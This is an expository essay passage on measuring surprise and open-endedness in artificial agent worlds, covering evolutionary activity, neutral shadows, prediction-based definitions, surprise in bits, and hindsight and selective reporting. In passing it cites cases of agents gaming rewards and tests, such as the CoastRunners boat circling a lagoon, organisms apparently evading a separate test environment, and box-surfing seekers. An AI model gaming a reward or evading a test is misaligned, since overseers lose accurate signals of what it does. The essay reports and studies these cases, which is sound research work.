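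Some researchers have made unexpectedness a goal for agents. *Role of Simplicity in Creative Behaviour* (2016) proposes that agents choose the actions that maximise it. Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, tried this with language-model agents that draw on a shared canvas, each controlling a square of 20 × 20 pixels. Without constraints, 25 agents produced elaborate separate pictures. The canvas became more coherent when Auber told the agents to maximise unexpectedness, although limiting the length of their descriptions had already increased its coherence. Auber calls the experiments preliminary. Once agents aim for a high unexpectedness score, that score is no longer independent evidence that anyone was surprised.

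### Measures of continuing novelty

Other measures concern whether a world keeps producing new things. Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard introduced "evolutionary activity" in the early 1990s. They give each component of an evolving population, such as a gene, a counter that goes up at every time step while the component is present:

activity of component i at time t = number of steps up to t in which i was present

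A useful gene persists and builds up a high count, but a useless one sometimes does too, by luck. Later versions of the method therefore run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the world with the same births, deaths and mutations, in which chance alone decides which organisms reproduce. If no gene in the shadow lasts longer than 200 steps, a gene that reaches 201 in the original world counts as a new adaptation. Researchers can then plot how many genes pass that threshold over time. Bedau and Packard later found that activity kept growing in the fossil record, but not in the artificial worlds they tested.

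The shadow is useful because it supplies a comparison that most accounts of emergence lack. Its weak point is the choice of components, since counting strategies requires already knowing what they are. Someone who counted "locking the ramps" and "riding a box" as components of hide-and-seek, for example, would see new ones appear until about 458 million episodes and then none. Counting genes or network settings avoids this problem, but it no longer measures strategies.

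In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition of open-endedness that does not need a list of components. An observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as strategies or designs, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both novel and learnable. It is novel if, once the observer stops studying it, later products eventually become harder and harder to predict. It is learnable if studying more of the series makes any given later product easier to predict.

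The table shows what this would look like, with invented prediction errors in bits.

| The observer has studied | Error on the 20th product | Error on the 40th | Error on the 80th |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| The first 10 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| The first 15 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The rise in errors from left to right is novelty, and the fall from top to bottom is learnability. Random noise is unpredictable, but it would give the same error in every cell of the table, so it is neither novel nor learnable in this sense. A game that cycles through rock, paper and scissors is learnable, but it soon stops being novel because the errors stop rising. *Role of Simplicity in Creative Behaviour* describes a related idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who defines interest as the rate at which an observer's best compression of a situation improves. Noise is uninteresting by this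 definition because it never gets easier to compress.

No finite experiment can confirm open-endedness, because its definition covers the whole future. Hide-and-seek might have looked open-ended for hundreds of millions of games. The result also depends on what the observer records. An observer who records the exact position of every box could find endless novelty in trivial rearrangements, much as the curiosity-driven agents did when their list of possible states was too long.

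### Surprise in bits

The simplest measure of surprise is based on the probability p that someone gave an outcome before it happened. Their surprise is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half gives 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

Suppose a designer predicts how far agents will get in a hide-and-seek experiment. She estimates a 38 percent chance that they will stop before learning to defend against ramps, a 60 percent chance that ramp defence will be the last stage, and a 2 percent chance that they will find any further strategy. If ramp defence is the last stage, her surprise is −log₂ 0.60, or about 0.7 bits. If the agents start surfing on boxes, her surprise is −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6 bits.

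The formula's result is only as reliable as the designer's 2 percent estimate. A designer who had not written the estimate down might misremember it after watching the seekers surf.

| When she states the probability | Probability of a further strategy | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run, in writing | 2% | 5.6 bits |
| Afterwards, when surfing seems obvious | 20% | 2.3 bits |
| Afterwards, when surfing makes a good story | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

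The same run can therefore give almost any number, even if the designer is honest each time. She also has to decide in advance what counts as a further strategy. If she can decide afterwards that surfing is just another way of using ramps, she can reduce 5.6 bits to less than one. It would be better if someone else made that decision, preferably someone who has not seen her forecast.

A single high value may also depend more on the forecaster than on the world. Another designer who gave further strategies a 50 percent chance would get 1 bit of surprise from the same run. The average over many runs is more informative. If further strategies appear in 2 runs out of 100, the designer with the 2 percent forecast averages 0.14 bits of surprise per run. If they appear in 30 runs out of 100, she averages 1.7 bits, which is good evidence that she does not understand her own world.

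Among the earlier cases, AlphaGo's move 37 comes closest to having a numerical measure of surprise. Its estimated probability was one in 10,000, which is 13.3 bits. This measures how surprising the move was to someone expecting a human move, not to AlphaGo's builders.

### Hindsight and the missing ordinary runs

Lehman and colleagues believe that experimenters are generally in a good position to report their own surprise. This is reasonable for the feeling of surprise, but the formula uses what they would have predicted beforehand, which they are less likely to report accurately. Hindsight bias and the wish to tell a good story distort their memory of it in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think that the two errors cancel.

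What researchers did before a result can show what they took for granted. OpenAI included CoastRunners in its racing benchmark, which it probably would not have done if it had expected a boat to circle in a lagoon. Ofria built a separate test environment for his organisms, so he presumably thought it would catch the fast replicators. Such decisions are harder to misremember than feelings, but they don't show how confident the researchers were.

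Selective reporting is a harder problem, because even accurate individual reports can't correct it. Nobody knows how many experiments produced the 90 submissions to the 2018 collection. If there were 1,000, 9 percent of them produced a surprise worth submitting. If there were 100,000, the figure is 0.09 percent. Lehman and colleagues write that the diversity of their anecdotes shows "how common and widespread" such results are, but diversity can only show that they are widespread, not that they are common.

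Their best reply is that selection also hides surprises. Researchers usually treat these surprises as obstacles, so they fix the bug, run the experiment again and publish the second result. The first result is only passed on as a story at conferences. The published record may therefore contain far fewer surprises than occurred. That seems right, and it is a good reason to collect anecdotes, but the true rate is still unknown because selection can both exaggerate and hide surprises.

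Reports of surprise are also subject to a selection effect that better reporting would not remove. When designers foresee a loophole, they close it before the run, as the *AgentGarten* researchers did. The remaining loopholes are ones nobody foresaw, so nearly every specification failure will surprise its designers, even if they prevented most of the possible ones. Designers who are good at foreseeing loopholes can therefore still have a long list of surprising failures, and judging their foresight would require knowing how many loopholes they closed.

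A few studies report all their runs. Replicators came to dominate about 40 percent of the standard soups in *Computational Life*, and larger networks did worse with five of the nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tested. Each figure measures how often a particular event occurred, and the second comes from rewards chosen because they were faulty. Neither measures the share of experiments that surprise the people running them.

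Forecasts recorded in advance are even rarer. Ronald and colleagues suggested in 1999 that some researchers would want to document their expectations before claiming emergence. The hide-and-seek, XLand and large-scale foraging studies all appeared without a dated list of expected strategies. Downes and colleagues fixed their hypotheses before their full run, but these concerned how much material agents would request, not which strategies they might invent. Conway's public conjecture that no finite pattern in his game could grow without limit, which was soon disproved, is both the clearest recorded forecast and the oldest. He gave no probability, and he offered his prize for either a proof or a disproof, so the prize does not show how confident he was.

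To measure surprise properly, a study would need designers to list the strategies they expect in each of many worlds and give each a probability, leaving some for "anything else" to cover strategies they have not thought of. Someone independent would then classify what the agents did, and the researchers would publish every run, including the uninteresting ones. However, writing the list would change the experiment. A designer who tries to imagine how a seeker might get over a wall may well think of the box and fix the movement rule before the first game.
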